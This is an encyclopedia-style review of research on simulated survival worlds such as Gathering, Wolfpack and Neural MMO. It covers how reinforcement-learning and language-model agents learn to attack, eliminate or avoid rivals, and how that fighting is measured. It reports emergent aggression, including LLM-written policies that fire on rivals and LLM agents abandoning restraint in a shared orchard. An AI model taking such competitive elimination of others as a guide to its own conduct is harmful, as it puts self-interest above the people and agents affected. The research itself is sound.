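# Combat and the elimination of rivals among AI agents in simulated survival worlds

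## Learned agents, elimination and how fighting is measured

Since the 2010s, AI researchers have trained groups of agents, programs that each control one body, in shared simulated worlds. These are usually simple games in which each agent has to gather food, hold ground or stay alive. Many of the worlds also let agents hurt one another, and in many of those the agents have learned to do so. They shoot rivals off a patch of apples, push opponents over, or kill for the food a victim carries. In other worlds with similar weapons, the agents mostly keep apart. Some researchers treat these experiments as models of human conflict over scarce goods. Others use them to train more capable agents, since the task gets harder as an agent's rivals improve. The experiments also bear on the more general question of when an AI system will fight without having been trained to.

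### Learning among other learners

In most of the experiments the agents begin by acting at random and improve by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The world advances in steps. At each step an agent receives an observation, typically a window of the map around its own position, and takes an action such as a move, a turn or an attack. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, nearly always a neural network. The game then updates and returns a number to the agent, the reward. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, for example, paid their agents 1 for each apple. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

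return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At 0.99, the default that Leibo and colleagues used, an apple eaten 25 steps from now counts for about 0.78 of an apple eaten now. At 0.9 it counts for about 0.07. This matters a good deal for fighting, because an attack usually takes time now, and any benefit comes later, as food the attacker collects after the rival has gone.

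A second learning agent in the same world complicates learning. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, give the example of two agents learning rock-paper-scissors. If agent A always plays rock, agent B does best to always play paper. Once A's policy changes, paper may start to lose, even though the rules are the same. The environment has changed from B's point of view, which researchers call non-stationarity or the moving target problem. An agent can try to learn the other agents' policies or, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, treat those agents as part of the environment and a source of noise.

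Leibo and colleagues took the simpler approach of training agents that do not reason about what a rival is learning. Each agent sees a rival as a patch of moving pixels whose presence is associated with getting more or fewer apples, and adapts to it only through the experience that the rival's behavior generates. The value of an attack therefore depends on how rivals currently behave. An attack that increases an agent's reward against rivals that have not yet learned to dodge may stop doing so later in the same training run.

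### Self-play, and games in which nobody has to lose

Designers often supply the rivals by self-play, training an agent against current or past copies of itself. Maisonhaute and colleagues also record a looser use of the term, which covers any group of agents that share a learning algorithm. Self-play is attractive because the opponent is always about as good as the learner. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies the method to drones chasing a target, lists two of its known faults: the agent fits its play too closely to a single opponent, and it forgets how to beat earlier versions. Designers usually address these faults by mixing in old opponents. OpenAI trained its agents for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams fight to destroy each other's base, with 80% of games against the latest version and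 20% against past ones, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

How much an agent gains from a rival's loss depends on how their rewards are related. In a zero-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to zero, so with two players, whatever one loses the other gains. With three or more, an agent that harms a rival may not benefit, because the gain may go to a bystander.

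Most survival worlds are general-sum games, in which all the agents can do well or badly together. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of agents that each collect resources for themselves. What one agent collects doesn't lower another's score, but it leaves less for the others to collect. In such a game, an attacker gains from hurting a rival only indirectly, for example by getting the food the rival would have eaten. Whether that gain justifies the attack depends on how much food there is and how long the rival stays away.

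### Eliminating, disabling, avoiding

Elimination takes an opponent out of play, either temporarily or, in worlds with permanent death, for good. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built an apple-gathering game in which each agent has a "time-out beam". The beam removes any agent it hits for 25 steps (the removal time), after which the agent returns to the game (respawns).

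Disabling an opponent leaves it on the map but unable to act effectively. *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes a survival world in which one of the three attacks does little damage but freezes its target in place for two steps. The attacker can use those steps either to close in for a kill or to get away.

Avoidance means keeping away from opponents instead of fighting them. It is the easiest of these behaviors to overlook because it consists largely of encounters that do not happen. Suarez and colleagues observed it in the same world, where agents spread over more of the map as their number grew.

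### How fighting enters a game

Sometimes the designer rewards fighting directly. Farama, the foundation that maintains the simulator MAgent2, documents a battle between two teams of 81 agents in which, by default, each attack carries a penalty of 0.1 and an attack on an opponent earns a reward of 0.2. A hit therefore gives the attacker a net gain even if nobody dies. Such agents may develop tactics worth studying, but they fight because they are rewarded for it.

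In other games, such as wrestling and Dota 2, an agent can win only by defeating an opponent. Some kind of fighting is therefore certain from the start, even if the agent is rewarded only for winning. The agent still has to learn how to fight during training, perhaps in ways the designer did not foresee.

Worlds that reward only food or survival are the most informative about emergence, meaning behavior that nobody specified. The agents of Leibo and colleagues receive no reward for hitting a rival, and those of Suarez and colleagues receive only a reward of 1 for every step they stay alive. An agent could in principle spend its whole life foraging and never attack, so if it does attack, it has learned to do so as a means to something else. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) drops the reward altogether. Its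 agents reproduce when they have gathered enough resources, each child inherits a mutated copy of its parent's network, and a killer can eat what its victim was carrying. Attacking spreads if the lineages that attack leave more descendants.

A designer can encourage fighting without writing it into the reward. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an environment, which fixes what actions exist and what they do, from a task, which adds the reward, the discount factor and the conditions for starting and stopping. In the world of Suarez and colleagues, the task is only to survive. But the environment transfers one point of food and one of water to the attacker for every point of damage, which the designers intended as an incentive to fight. They also deliberately made the close-range attack too strong, to check that agents would learn to use it. Combat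 in that world is therefore emergent in a weaker sense than the reward alone suggests.

The beam used by Perolat and colleagues is a cleaner test. Neither the shooter nor the target gains or loses any reward from a hit, and the shooter loses time chasing and aiming. The shooter can benefit only by eating apples that the absent rival would have eaten.

### What the measures record

Returns are a poor guide to agents' behavior in general-sum games. Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number describes the state of such a game. Partway through training, their agents became so efficient at harvesting that they stripped the map of apples and collected less than half as many per episode as they had when acting at random. The returns alone would not show whether the agents were fighting at the time, so researchers count behavior directly.

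**Attack rate** is the number of attacks per unit of time. Leibo and colleagues count uses of the beam only over steps when both agents are in play. If a rival is out for half of a 1,000-step game and the agent fires 50 times while the rival is in play, the rate is 10% by this method but 5% over the whole game. Counting every step would make a world with long removal times look more peaceful than it is.

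Some attacks are random, because agents in training occasionally take random actions to keep exploring. In the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, the share of random actions fell to 10% and the beam was one of eight actions, so an agent would fire it by chance about once every 80 steps, or a dozen times per episode. A rate near that level is not evidence that the agents learned to attack. Random actions are a bigger problem in the world of Suarez and colleagues, where the attack options don't include "pass". Every agent submits an attack at every step, and the game ignores those that can't be carried out, so the number of attacks submitted would be at its maximum even if the agents never fought.

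Checking whether agents attack more when attacking is useful helps distinguish learned attacks from random firing. Perolat and colleagues' agents began by firing at random, learned to stop while apples were plentiful, and started again once apples ran short.

Crowding raises the attack rate too. If a policy strikes whatever comes within reach, the same policy will strike more often on a crowded map. A fairer measure would divide the number of attacks by the number of steps in which a rival is in range.

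A low kill count may mean that agents seldom attack, or that their targets have become good at escaping. Leibo and colleagues found that when agents learned from a larger store of past experience, evasion improved more than aim did. The count also depends on the rules. If an agent is removed for 25 steps after each elimination, it can be eliminated at most about 40 times in 1,000 steps, compared with about ten times if it is removed for 100 steps.

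Perolat and colleagues measure "peace", the average number of agents in play at each step, rather than counting hits. With twelve agents, 1,000 steps and 100 eliminations lasting 25 steps each, peace is 9.5. This measures how much elimination reduces the number of agents in play, but a few long removals and many short ones can give the same figure.

Bejjani and colleagues report attacks and kills separately, and which agents appear more violent depends on the measure used. They compared agents that could see their surroundings with blind ones, in four runs of each. On a grid of 512 by 512 cells, the sighted agents spent an average of 1.5% of their actions on attacks and made 0.75 kills per attack, while the blind agents spent 4.5% and made 0.38. Multiplying these averages suggests that the blind agents made roughly one and a half times as many kills per agent.

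In some runs, blind agents scored more than one kill per attack. This doesn't necessarily reflect good aim, because an attack in this world kills everyone in a three-by-three square. When Bejjani and colleagues inspected the runs, they found that high kill rates sometimes came from agents bunched together in one place. On a smaller grid, 128 by 128, blind and sighted agents both had an attack rate of 1.1% when one run was excluded. Including that run raises the blind agents' rate to 14.8%, because its population was dying out and a handful of survivors set the average.

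**Time alive.** An agent can live long because it kills rivals, because it hides, or because its rivals are bad at finding food. Suarez and colleagues warn that mean lifetimes are not comparable between their experiments, because how hard it is to survive depends on the number and skill of the other agents. They compare two populations by putting both in the same world.

**Map coverage**, the share of the map that agents visit, is an indirect sign of avoidance. Agents may spread out to escape attack or because their neighbors have eaten everything nearby, and their movements look the same on the map in both cases.

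How much an agent's **win rate** reveals about its skill depends on its opponents. An agent playing an exact copy of itself in an even game wins half the decided games on average, however skilled it is. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes games in which one policy beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first, so they can't be ranked. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always plays paper wins every game against opponents that always play rock. Win rate also doesn't show how an agent won. When the last survivor wins, an agent can win by hiding until the others have killed one another.

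## The Gathering and Wolfpack games

Leibo and colleagues built a game called Gathering to test whether agents would come into conflict when apples were scarce. Two agents share a small grid with a cluster of apples in it. An agent that walks onto an apple earns 1, and the apple disappears for a fixed number of steps before it grows back. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the rival from the game for a fixed time, after which it returns. Hits carry no reward, so an agent's only reason to fire is that all the apples are its own while the rival is away. (The simulator MAgent has a gathering game of its own, with different rules.)

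The experimenters could independently vary how long an apple takes to grow back and how long a tagged agent stays out, while keeping everything else the same. Few later studies of combat between agents isolate its causes so cleanly.

### How a beam that pays nothing gains value

Each agent's policy is a deep Q-network. This is a neural network that takes in the agent's current view, 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and produces one number for each of the eight available actions. The number estimates the return the agent will collect if it takes that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. Apart from the random moves it makes to explore, the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Training draws on stored experience and repeatedly corrects the estimates:

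Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the view, a is the action, r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next view and α is a small step size. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next view.

Firing the beam never produces a reward r, so it can gain value only through the second term. Situations without the rival lead to more apples, so their estimated values rise first. Part of that value then passes back to the hit that removes the rival, then to the earlier hit, and then to the turn that brought the rival into line. It is multiplied by another factor of γ at each step back.

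The two agents learned separately, each with its own reward and its own network of two hidden layers with 32 units. Training ran for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The networks had no memory of earlier steps, so neither agent could track which of them had fired first.

### Scarcity and removal time

Agents fired more often in worlds where apples grew back slowly or where a tagged agent stayed out for a long time. The firing rate includes shots that missed. The differences between worlds appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where further training changed the rate, it almost always raised it.

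In the most abundant worlds, apples grew back faster than a single agent could pick them, so removing the rival could not increase the harvest. Even agents that gave great weight to future rewards did not learn to attack there. If agents in other worlds had been firing the beam for some reason unrelated to apples, agents in these worlds should have fired it too.

Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "conflict-cost", since it sets how much harvesting an agent loses when its rival tags it. The name suggests that raising the cost should discourage fighting. It did the opposite, because the number that measures the victim's loss also measures the attacker's gain. Lining up two hits takes about as much effort whether the rival then disappears for a moment or for a long stretch, and the long stretch yields more apples. (With more rivals on the map the calculation changes, since others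 share the benefit.)

The victim's loss could deter an attacker only if the attacker expected to suffer the same loss in turn. These agents had no memory, so neither could hold its fire on condition that the other did the same, and an agent cannot shoot back while it is out of the game. A long removal time also makes being hit worse, which is a reason to shoot first.

### Changing the learner

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents while keeping the rules fixed. Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to future rewards, attacked more. The researchers think this is likely because tagging brings a reward only later.

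A larger store of past experience had the opposite effect. Agents that learned from a million stored steps fired less than those that learned from 100,000, which the paper attributes to their rivals having become better at dodging.

Larger networks attacked more in Gathering, but a second game in the same paper, Wolfpack, shows that greater capability does not simply make agents more aggressive. In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The game's premise is that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two can guard it. The wolves cannot attack each other, so the uncooperative choice is to hunt alone. A larger team bonus and a wider capture radius both led to more joint captures. Some pairs met first and then hunted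 together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited beside it for its partner.

Larger networks hunted together more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by which skill is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, agents can pick apples while paying almost no attention to each other, but hitting a moving rival takes close attention, so attacking is the more complex skill. In Wolfpack, a small network can manage hunting alone, and arriving together is the more complex skill. On this account, extra capacity lets agents learn the harder behavior in each game. The explanation fits the curves well, but it remains an interpretation because the experiment did not separately measure how well the agents aimed. It varied network size and recorded only beam use and joint captures.

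Wolves with a higher discount factor hunted alone more often, so the discount factor doesn't follow the same pattern. The argument about delayed apples doesn't apply to wolves.

### Greed and fear

Game theorists usually study such conflicts in a much barer form. Two players each choose once, to cooperate or to defect, and four payoffs describe the game. R goes to each player if both cooperate and P to each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (for sucker). The game is a social dilemma if R exceeds both P and S, if 2R exceeds T + S, and if the players have at least one of two motives to defect. Greed is present when T > R, so that exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with one. Fear is present when P > S, so that a player facing a defector does better to defect as well. The standard examples in Leibo and colleagues' paper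 differ in which motive they contain:

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Gathering has no "cooperate" action. An agent makes a thousand small moves, and only its policy as a whole can be peaceful or aggressive, so Leibo and colleagues treated the choice of a policy as a single decision. They classed policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and those trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They then drew policies from the two sets, had them play each other for an episode, and entered the rewards in the matching cell of a two-by-two table. They repeated this until the averages settled, then did the same for each combination of apple respawn time and removal time.

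Some combinations gave no dilemma. Most of those that did were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both greed and fear are motives for aggression. Greed is a motive because an aggressive policy paired with a peaceful one gets the apples to itself. Fear is a motive because a peaceful policy does worse against an aggressive one than if it had fought. Two aggressive policies tend to take turns removing each other, so each has some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful policy facing an aggressive one never gets.

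The "cooperators" in this analysis are agents from worlds where attacking gained them little, and they may be peaceful only because they never learned to attack. The method also leaves out policies that fall between the two sets. It shows what a player would gain by swapping one trained policy for another, but not that either agent weighed the options.

In Wolfpack the same procedure produced all three of the standard games. Both worlds contain Prisoner's Dilemmas, but a larger network increased defection in Gathering and reduced it in Wolfpack. A theorist working only from the payoff tables could miss this difference, because the tables omit how hard each policy is to learn. That difficulty partly determines what agents end up doing when they begin with random actions.

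*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends the two motives, greed and fear, to larger groups. Greed is present if defectors earn more than cooperators when many others cooperate, and fear is present if defectors earn more when few others cooperate.

### Apples that stop growing back

In Gathering, apples regrow on a fixed schedule however many the agents eat. Removing a rival changes who gets the apples, and the time spent aiming reduces the pair's total harvest. Fighting can affect the group differently in games where overharvesting destroys the supply.

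In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, an empty spot can regrow an apple only if other apples remain within two squares; otherwise it stays empty for the rest of the episode. The chance of regrowth per step is 1% with one or two apples nearby, 5% with three or four, and 10% with more. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest without exhausting the apples, but twelve agents together did not. From about episode 900 of training, they were stripping the map, at worst by around the middle of each episode.

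Recovery began around episode 1,500, as the agents started using the time-out beam again, at first only when apples were very scarce and later when they were more plentiful. Fewer agents remained in play, and the total harvest eventually rose to slightly above its level at the start of training. Apples now lasted through the episode because several agents were always out of play, so the others could eat freely without using up the stock. In a control experiment without the beam, agents frequently ran out of apples before the episode ended.

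Each agent fired for its own benefit, and the apples survived as a side effect. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes the same sequence in a version of the game called Harvest and attributes its sustainability to the exclusion of competitors, not to voluntary restraint.

Perolat and colleagues also tested whether exclusion could be effectively permanent when each removal lasts only 25 steps. They gave the beam to just one of the twelve agents. It learned to patrol a small territory, keep the others out and harvest there sustainably. It earned more than the eleven unarmed agents, which exhausted most of the rest of the map. When all twelve had the beam, the outcome depended on the map's walls. Where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard one could take most of the apples for a long time. If one region was richer than the others, the early leader kept its advantage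 throughout training. Being first gave no such advantage on maps with extra entrances or no walls.

Removing some agents relieved the pressure on the apples, but individual incentives led to more tagging than was best for the group. Perolat and colleagues plotted the average returns of tagging and non-tagging policies against the number of agents of each kind. Late in training, taggers earned more than non-taggers whatever the others did, so universal tagging was the equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain by switching policy alone. The group's average return, however, was highest when seven agents did not tag.

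HarvestPatch, a six-player descendant of this game, makes overharvesting even harder to undo. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which apples grow in separate patches. An empty spot takes 40 steps on average to regrow if at least three apples remain in its patch, but 1,000 steps, a whole episode, if only one remains. A hit from the beam removes a player for 50 steps, twice as long as in Perolat and colleagues' game. McKee and colleagues note that players can use tagging to reduce the effective size of the group and so ease the dilemma. They rely on the earlier work for evidence of this effect, since their own experiments test how well agents cope with unfamiliar maps and partners.

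These games are still used as benchmarks. SocialJax, by Guo and colleagues, trains agents at least 50 times faster than the older suite from which most of its games come. It includes a commons with two rooms of apples, each with one entrance that a single agent can defend by zapping intruders. In a variant, each room has two entrances and needs two defenders. SocialJax measures cooperation in the commons games by counting the apples left on the map. Perolat and colleagues' result shows a weakness in that measure. Many apples may be left because the agents are holding back or because they are keeping one another out of play, and only a count of removals would distinguish these two explanations.

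### Language models in the same games

Recent studies use large language models instead of trial-and-error learning. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write policies for Gathering as Python programs. Ten agents all ran the same program on a map with about 120 apples. Apples took 25 steps to return, and two hits removed an agent for 25 steps. The model revised its program after each test, three times in all. In one condition it received only the average reward per agent, while in the other it also received four measures of group behavior, including equality and peace.

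The programs Gallego examined from the two conditions treated rivals differently. With reward alone, the model divided the map into vertical strips, one per agent, and added combat rules. Under these rules, an agent always fired if a shot could remove a rival directly ahead, turned to line up such a shot, chased a rival that had already taken one hit, and fled if it was one hit from removal itself. With the extra measures, the model assigned each square to whichever agent could reach it soonest, updated the division as agents moved, and never fired.

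Peaceful programs did not clearly collect more apples. Gemini's programs averaged 4.58 apples per step with reward alone and 4.59 with the extra measures, close to the maximum of about 4.8 that 120 apples on a 25-step timer can supply. Claude's averaged 3.47 and 3.53, but individual runs in the second condition ranged from 1.60 to 4.58. The combat code was compared using excerpts from representative runs, which do not establish a rate of attack for either condition. The added feedback may also have steered the models, since it included a definition of peace as the absence of aggressive beaming and a statement that a higher score meant less aggression.

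A more basic difference from the original experiment is that the score is the average over ten agents running one program, so apples that one copy takes from another add nothing to it. Tagging can only waste time, unlike in Leibo and colleagues' version, where each agent learned from its own harvest. A follow-up paper, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), makes the same point, that shared code turns the dilemma into a problem of coordination. In its four-agent version of the game, a second AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrote the instructions and tools given to the program-writing model, adding the advice that playing against copies of oneself implies never using the beam. All four runs settled on dividing the territory, and their harvests rose from starting points between 0.03 and 2.42 apples per step to between 2.47 and 2.52. These results show that language models can find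 the peaceful solution when a single score covers everyone, but not what the models would do as rivals.

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) returned to separate scores. Five language-model agents, each seeing only its own points, shared a regrowing orchard for five trials of up to 400 steps and carried written notes from one trial to the next. The instructions explained that a zap sends another agent back to a starting point and stops it from acting for 12 steps, without changing anyone's points. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5, running five copies of each model together on three maps.

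Every team exhausted the orchard. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 made it last much longer than other teams did by waiting for apples to regrow, and did best in the second trial. From the third trial on, nearly all of these agents wrote that restraint was not worthwhile because other agents stripped the patches anyway. When one Claude agent played with four different models, it gave up restraint, noting, "Apples held back mostly go to others." The orchard then ran out as quickly as it did for teams of the greedier models.

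Perolat and colleagues' agents faced the same problem and eventually learned to shoot their competitors. In their main results, Guo and colleagues report how long the orchard lasted and how the rewards were shared, but not how often agents zapped one another. Any zapping that took place was not enough to save the apples. Each hit also did less to reduce harvesting than in the older game, since it stopped a rival for 12 steps instead of 25, plus the walk back. The earlier agents played about 1,500 episodes before their tagging began to restore the harvest, while the language models, which had the rules in writing from the start, played five trials.

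## Neural MMO: population size, foraging and avoidance of combat

Neural MMO, a survival world that Suarez and colleagues introduced in 2019, is named after massively multiplayer online games (MMOs), in which large numbers of people share a persistent world. It holds up to 128 agents, compared with at most twelve learning agents in the games of the previous section. Attackers take food and water from their victims, whereas a hit in those earlier games earned the shooter nothing directly. An agent that dies never returns, but a new one soon replaces it.

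Each agent had many armed competitors and much to gain from hitting them. Suarez and colleagues nevertheless compared the way their agents spread over the map to the way animals spread out to avoid conflict. There is fairly good evidence that the agents spread out, but it is much less clear that they were avoiding combat.

### Food, water and health

The world is a grid of tiles, and time advances in steps called ticks. A new agent enters at a random point on the edge of the map with 32 food, 32 water and 10 health. It uses one food and one water per tick. It loses one health per tick while it is out of food, and another per tick while it is out of water. An agent that found nothing to eat or drink would run out of both after 32 ticks and die about five ticks later.

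Stepping next to a water tile adds 5 water, and water tiles never run dry, so food is the scarce resource. Stepping onto a forest tile adds 5 food and turns the tile into scrub, which has a 2.5% chance of growing back on each later tick. Regrowth therefore takes 40 ticks on average, and in that time an agent eats the food from eight tiles. A map can support about one agent for every eight forest tiles, so 128 agents need more than 1,000 of them, even if agents harvest each tile as soon as it regrows. Agents therefore have to search for food when the map is crowded, though a lone agent survives easily.

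Each agent sees the 15-by-15 square of tiles around it, including the position, health, food and water of any other agents there. It also sees whether they belong to its own species, the group of agents that share its network weights. On every tick it submits one move and one attack.

The only reward is 1 for each tick alive, with a discount factor of 0.99. For an agent that will live another T ticks, the return is:

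return = (1 − 0.99ᵀ) / (1 − 0.99)

The return is about 31 for the agent that starves after 37 ticks and approaches 100 for one that lives indefinitely. A kill can raise the return only by helping the killer live longer.

The spawn cap limits how many agents a world holds at once. Whenever the number alive is below the cap, one new agent enters per tick, so killing a competitor reduces competition only briefly. New agents are immune to attack for their first 15 ticks, which prevents established agents from waiting at the edge and killing newcomers as they appear, an exploit that players of online games call spawn killing.

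### What an attack is worth

An agent has three attacks, which differ in reach and strength. A range of one tile means the three-by-three square centered on the attacker.

| Attack | Damage | Range | Hits to kill a healthy agent | Food and water gained per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 10 | 1 tile | 1 | 10 of each |
| Ranged | 2 | up to 2 tiles | 5 | 2 of each |
| Mage | 1, and freezes the target for two ticks | up to 3 tiles | 10 | 1 of each |

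A melee hit does 10 damage, which kills an agent with full health at once, and transfers 10 food and 10 water to the attacker. A forest tile gives 5 food, so the attacker would have to find and eat two tiles and drink twice to gain as much by foraging. The kill takes one tick and covers the attacker's food and water needs for the next ten ticks.

The weaker attacks yield less per hit. A mage hit yields one food and one water, the same amount the attacker uses up in that tick. An attacker that hit on every tick could keep its supplies level without foraging, while its victim's supplies would fall at twice the normal rate.

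Melee is also the riskiest attack, because a target within reach can hit back. The agent that strikes first wins, and Suarez and colleagues note that this encourages agents to keep their distance. They had deliberately made melee too strong, so the rules gave every agent a reason to avoid others whether or not the map was crowded.

Two further details limit what can be inferred from the agents' behavior. There was no "pass" option, so an agent standing next to a valid target had to attack, though it could choose the mildest attack. In the main experiments, the game also picked the target, always the agent with the lowest health. An agent could therefore avoid fighting only by staying out of range, whereas in Gathering it could pick apples beside its rival and never fire.

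### Training in larger populations

Suarez and colleagues ran four experiments, with one, two, four and eight species. They allowed 16 agents per species, which gave maximum spawn caps of 16, 32, 64 and 128. Each experiment used 100 worlds at once. According to the paper's technical notes, each world's cap was drawn at random between 1 and the maximum, so many worlds in the largest experiment held far fewer than 128 agents.

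The researchers put agents from two experiments into the same world and measured how long each group lived, a method borrowed from commercial online games, whose operators sometimes merge two servers. They also varied how many agents the merged world could hold. Agents trained in larger populations consistently outlived those trained in smaller ones. The agents from small populations did worse even when the merged world was no more crowded than the one they had trained in, which Suarez and colleagues take as a sign that these agents' policies were brittle.

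The larger populations won even though each of their species had less data to learn from. Each update split a fixed amount of experience among the species, so each of eight species learned from less of it than a single species did. However, the number of agents and the number of species rose together in these four experiments. Agents from the largest experiment may have done better because they had met more rivals or because they had met more kinds of rival, and the tournaments cannot separate these two explanations.

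The researchers also ran tournaments between agents trained with combat and agents trained only to forage. With combat switched on, every population trained to fight clearly outperformed every population that had only foraged. This was a sanity check, and the result is unsurprising because the attacks that agents chose during the foraging runs had no effect, so those agents could not learn which attack to use or how far to stay from an armed neighbor. The tournament shows that combat skills help an agent that lives among fighters. Suarez and colleagues do not report a rematch with combat switched off, which would show whether learning to fight had made the agents worse foragers.

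### Separate species in separate places

The researchers then varied the number of agents and the number of species separately, on a single fixed map. Adding agents led the population to visit more of the map, and adding species led the species to settle in different regions. A single species tended to follow one deep path into the interior, while eight species made many shallower paths that overlapped little. *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to 32 species, by which point the agents were already using every available way of exploring the map.

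Suarez and colleagues attribute the separation to the shared weights. Members of a species all have the same policy, so none can outcompete the others. The species therefore tends to seek out an area with enough food for all its members.

Each agent in Neural MMO is rewarded only for its own survival, and nothing in the reward discourages it from killing members of its own species. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) propose that each agent also receive the rewards of the others, each multiplied by the share of genes the two agents have in common. If two agents shared three of four genes, an attack that lowered the victim's reward by 10 points would also lower the attacker's by 7.5. So far they have tested the idea only on networks of agents playing prisoner's dilemmas, where agents learned to cooperate with sufficiently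 close relatives. They propose a version of Neural MMO as a next step and expect unrelated agents to attack one another there when resources are scarce.

### How a neighbor changes expected survival

Map coverage shows where agents went but not why. To see more directly how agents respond to one another, Suarez and colleagues used a second output of the network, the value function, which estimates an agent's return from what it currently sees. The reward is 1 per tick, so the value is a discounted estimate of the agent's remaining lifetime. An agent that expects to live another 60 ticks has a value of about 45, and one that expects 50 has a value of about 40.

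The researchers fixed an agent at the center of a piece of map, placed an imaginary second agent on each visible tile in turn, and recorded the first agent's value each time. The results show how much each possible position of a neighbor matters.

After a few minutes of training, these pictures showed a bull's-eye around the agent, which the researchers interpret as avoidance of other agents. In a summary for OpenAI, where they did the work, Suarez and colleagues link the early bull's-eyes to more effective foraging. Agents came to value good fighting distances and angles of approach later, as they learned the combat rules.

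A different pattern appeared in preliminary runs in which agents learned to choose their own targets. Small squares of high value formed around the center, matching the attack ranges. These agents apparently expected to live longer with another agent in range than with one just outside it, as a predator might. The policies were noisy, but the runs suggest that some of the apparent avoidance depended on the game choosing the targets.

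The value function is a prediction learned from experience, and it does not separate causes. A close neighbor may lower the estimate because it is likely to attack, because it will eat the nearby food, or because the agent has mostly met neighbors where the food was already gone.

### Hunger or fear of attack

A larger population might cover more of a map because of hunger, fear of attack, or simply because more agents leave more tracks, even if each one behaves exactly as before. Only fear of attack would count as avoidance of combat, and the 2019 experiments alone cannot separate its effect from the other two.

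*The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment in which agents were trained with combat switched off and spawn caps of 4, 32 and 256. Agents ended up an average of 7.7 tiles from where they started under the smallest cap, 11.4 under the middle one and 15.4 under the largest. They lived for 89, 144 and 227 ticks respectively. The distances are averages per agent, so the increase is not simply due to there being more agents, and fear of attack can't explain it because no agent could attack. Agents trained in small populations crowded together and starved when they were put into more populated worlds.

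Competition for food is therefore enough to make agents spread out. The threat of attack may also have contributed in the 2019 experiments, but the spreading alone is not evidence that it did.

In *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents*, Choe, Sullivan and Suárez (2024) describe behavior that fits this explanation. They built several team games from parts of Neural MMO. In one that required foraging, teammates spread out to find food and water. In another, with combat but no foraging, they moved in tight formations. The danger of attack seems to have drawn these teams together rather than scattered them. The comparison is loose, since the games also differed in map size, team size and the number of computer-controlled enemies, and agents with teammates have a reason to gather that a solitary agent lacks.

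Population size also affected exploration less when the map changed from world to world. Populations of 8, 32 and 128 all explored varied maps well. An agent that always meets the same map can learn one route to food and repeat it, so in a small population it has little reason to go anywhere else. Agents that keep meeting new maps have to search whatever the population size. Suarez and colleagues concluded that covering the map was probably not the hard part of the game, and that the main benefit of larger populations was more robust policies.

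The separation of species has a more serious limitation. Suarez and colleagues write that clear pictures of it depend on a world in which interacting with other agents is unfavorable, and that they ensured this when they measured exploration. In combat settings with mixed incentives, the regions were noisy. The result therefore cannot show that agents prefer to avoid others when killing them is advantageous.

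Keeping a distance in this world also doesn't imply peaceful behavior. The trained agents learned to choose suitable attacks, to move sideways while fighting and to strike opportunistically from the edge of their range. An agent that stays two tiles from its neighbor is safe from melee but can use its ranged attack on every tick. On a map of positions, it would look the same as an agent avoiding contact.

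Suarez and colleagues do not report how many kills occurred at each population size, which would be the most useful evidence. Those counts would still have to be adjusted for crowding, since doubling the number of agents on a map roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs.

### Version 1.3: experience, levels and safer entry

The developers rewrote the combat rules repeatedly after 2019. In version 1.3, a melee hit was no longer certain to kill. Whether an attack landed and how much damage it did depended on the attack and on both agents' combat levels. Agents raised those levels by fighting, so a fight could now bring a long-term benefit as well as the food and water that attackers could still steal from their victims. Agents also started with less food and water, 10 of each instead of 32, although well-fed agents now regained lost health.

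Suarez and colleagues also tried a new way of protecting newcomers. On one map, agents entered in a small safe area with little or no food, so an agent that avoided all danger would soon starve. Farther out there was more food, but stronger agents could attack them there. Agents could attack only those within a fixed number of levels of their own.

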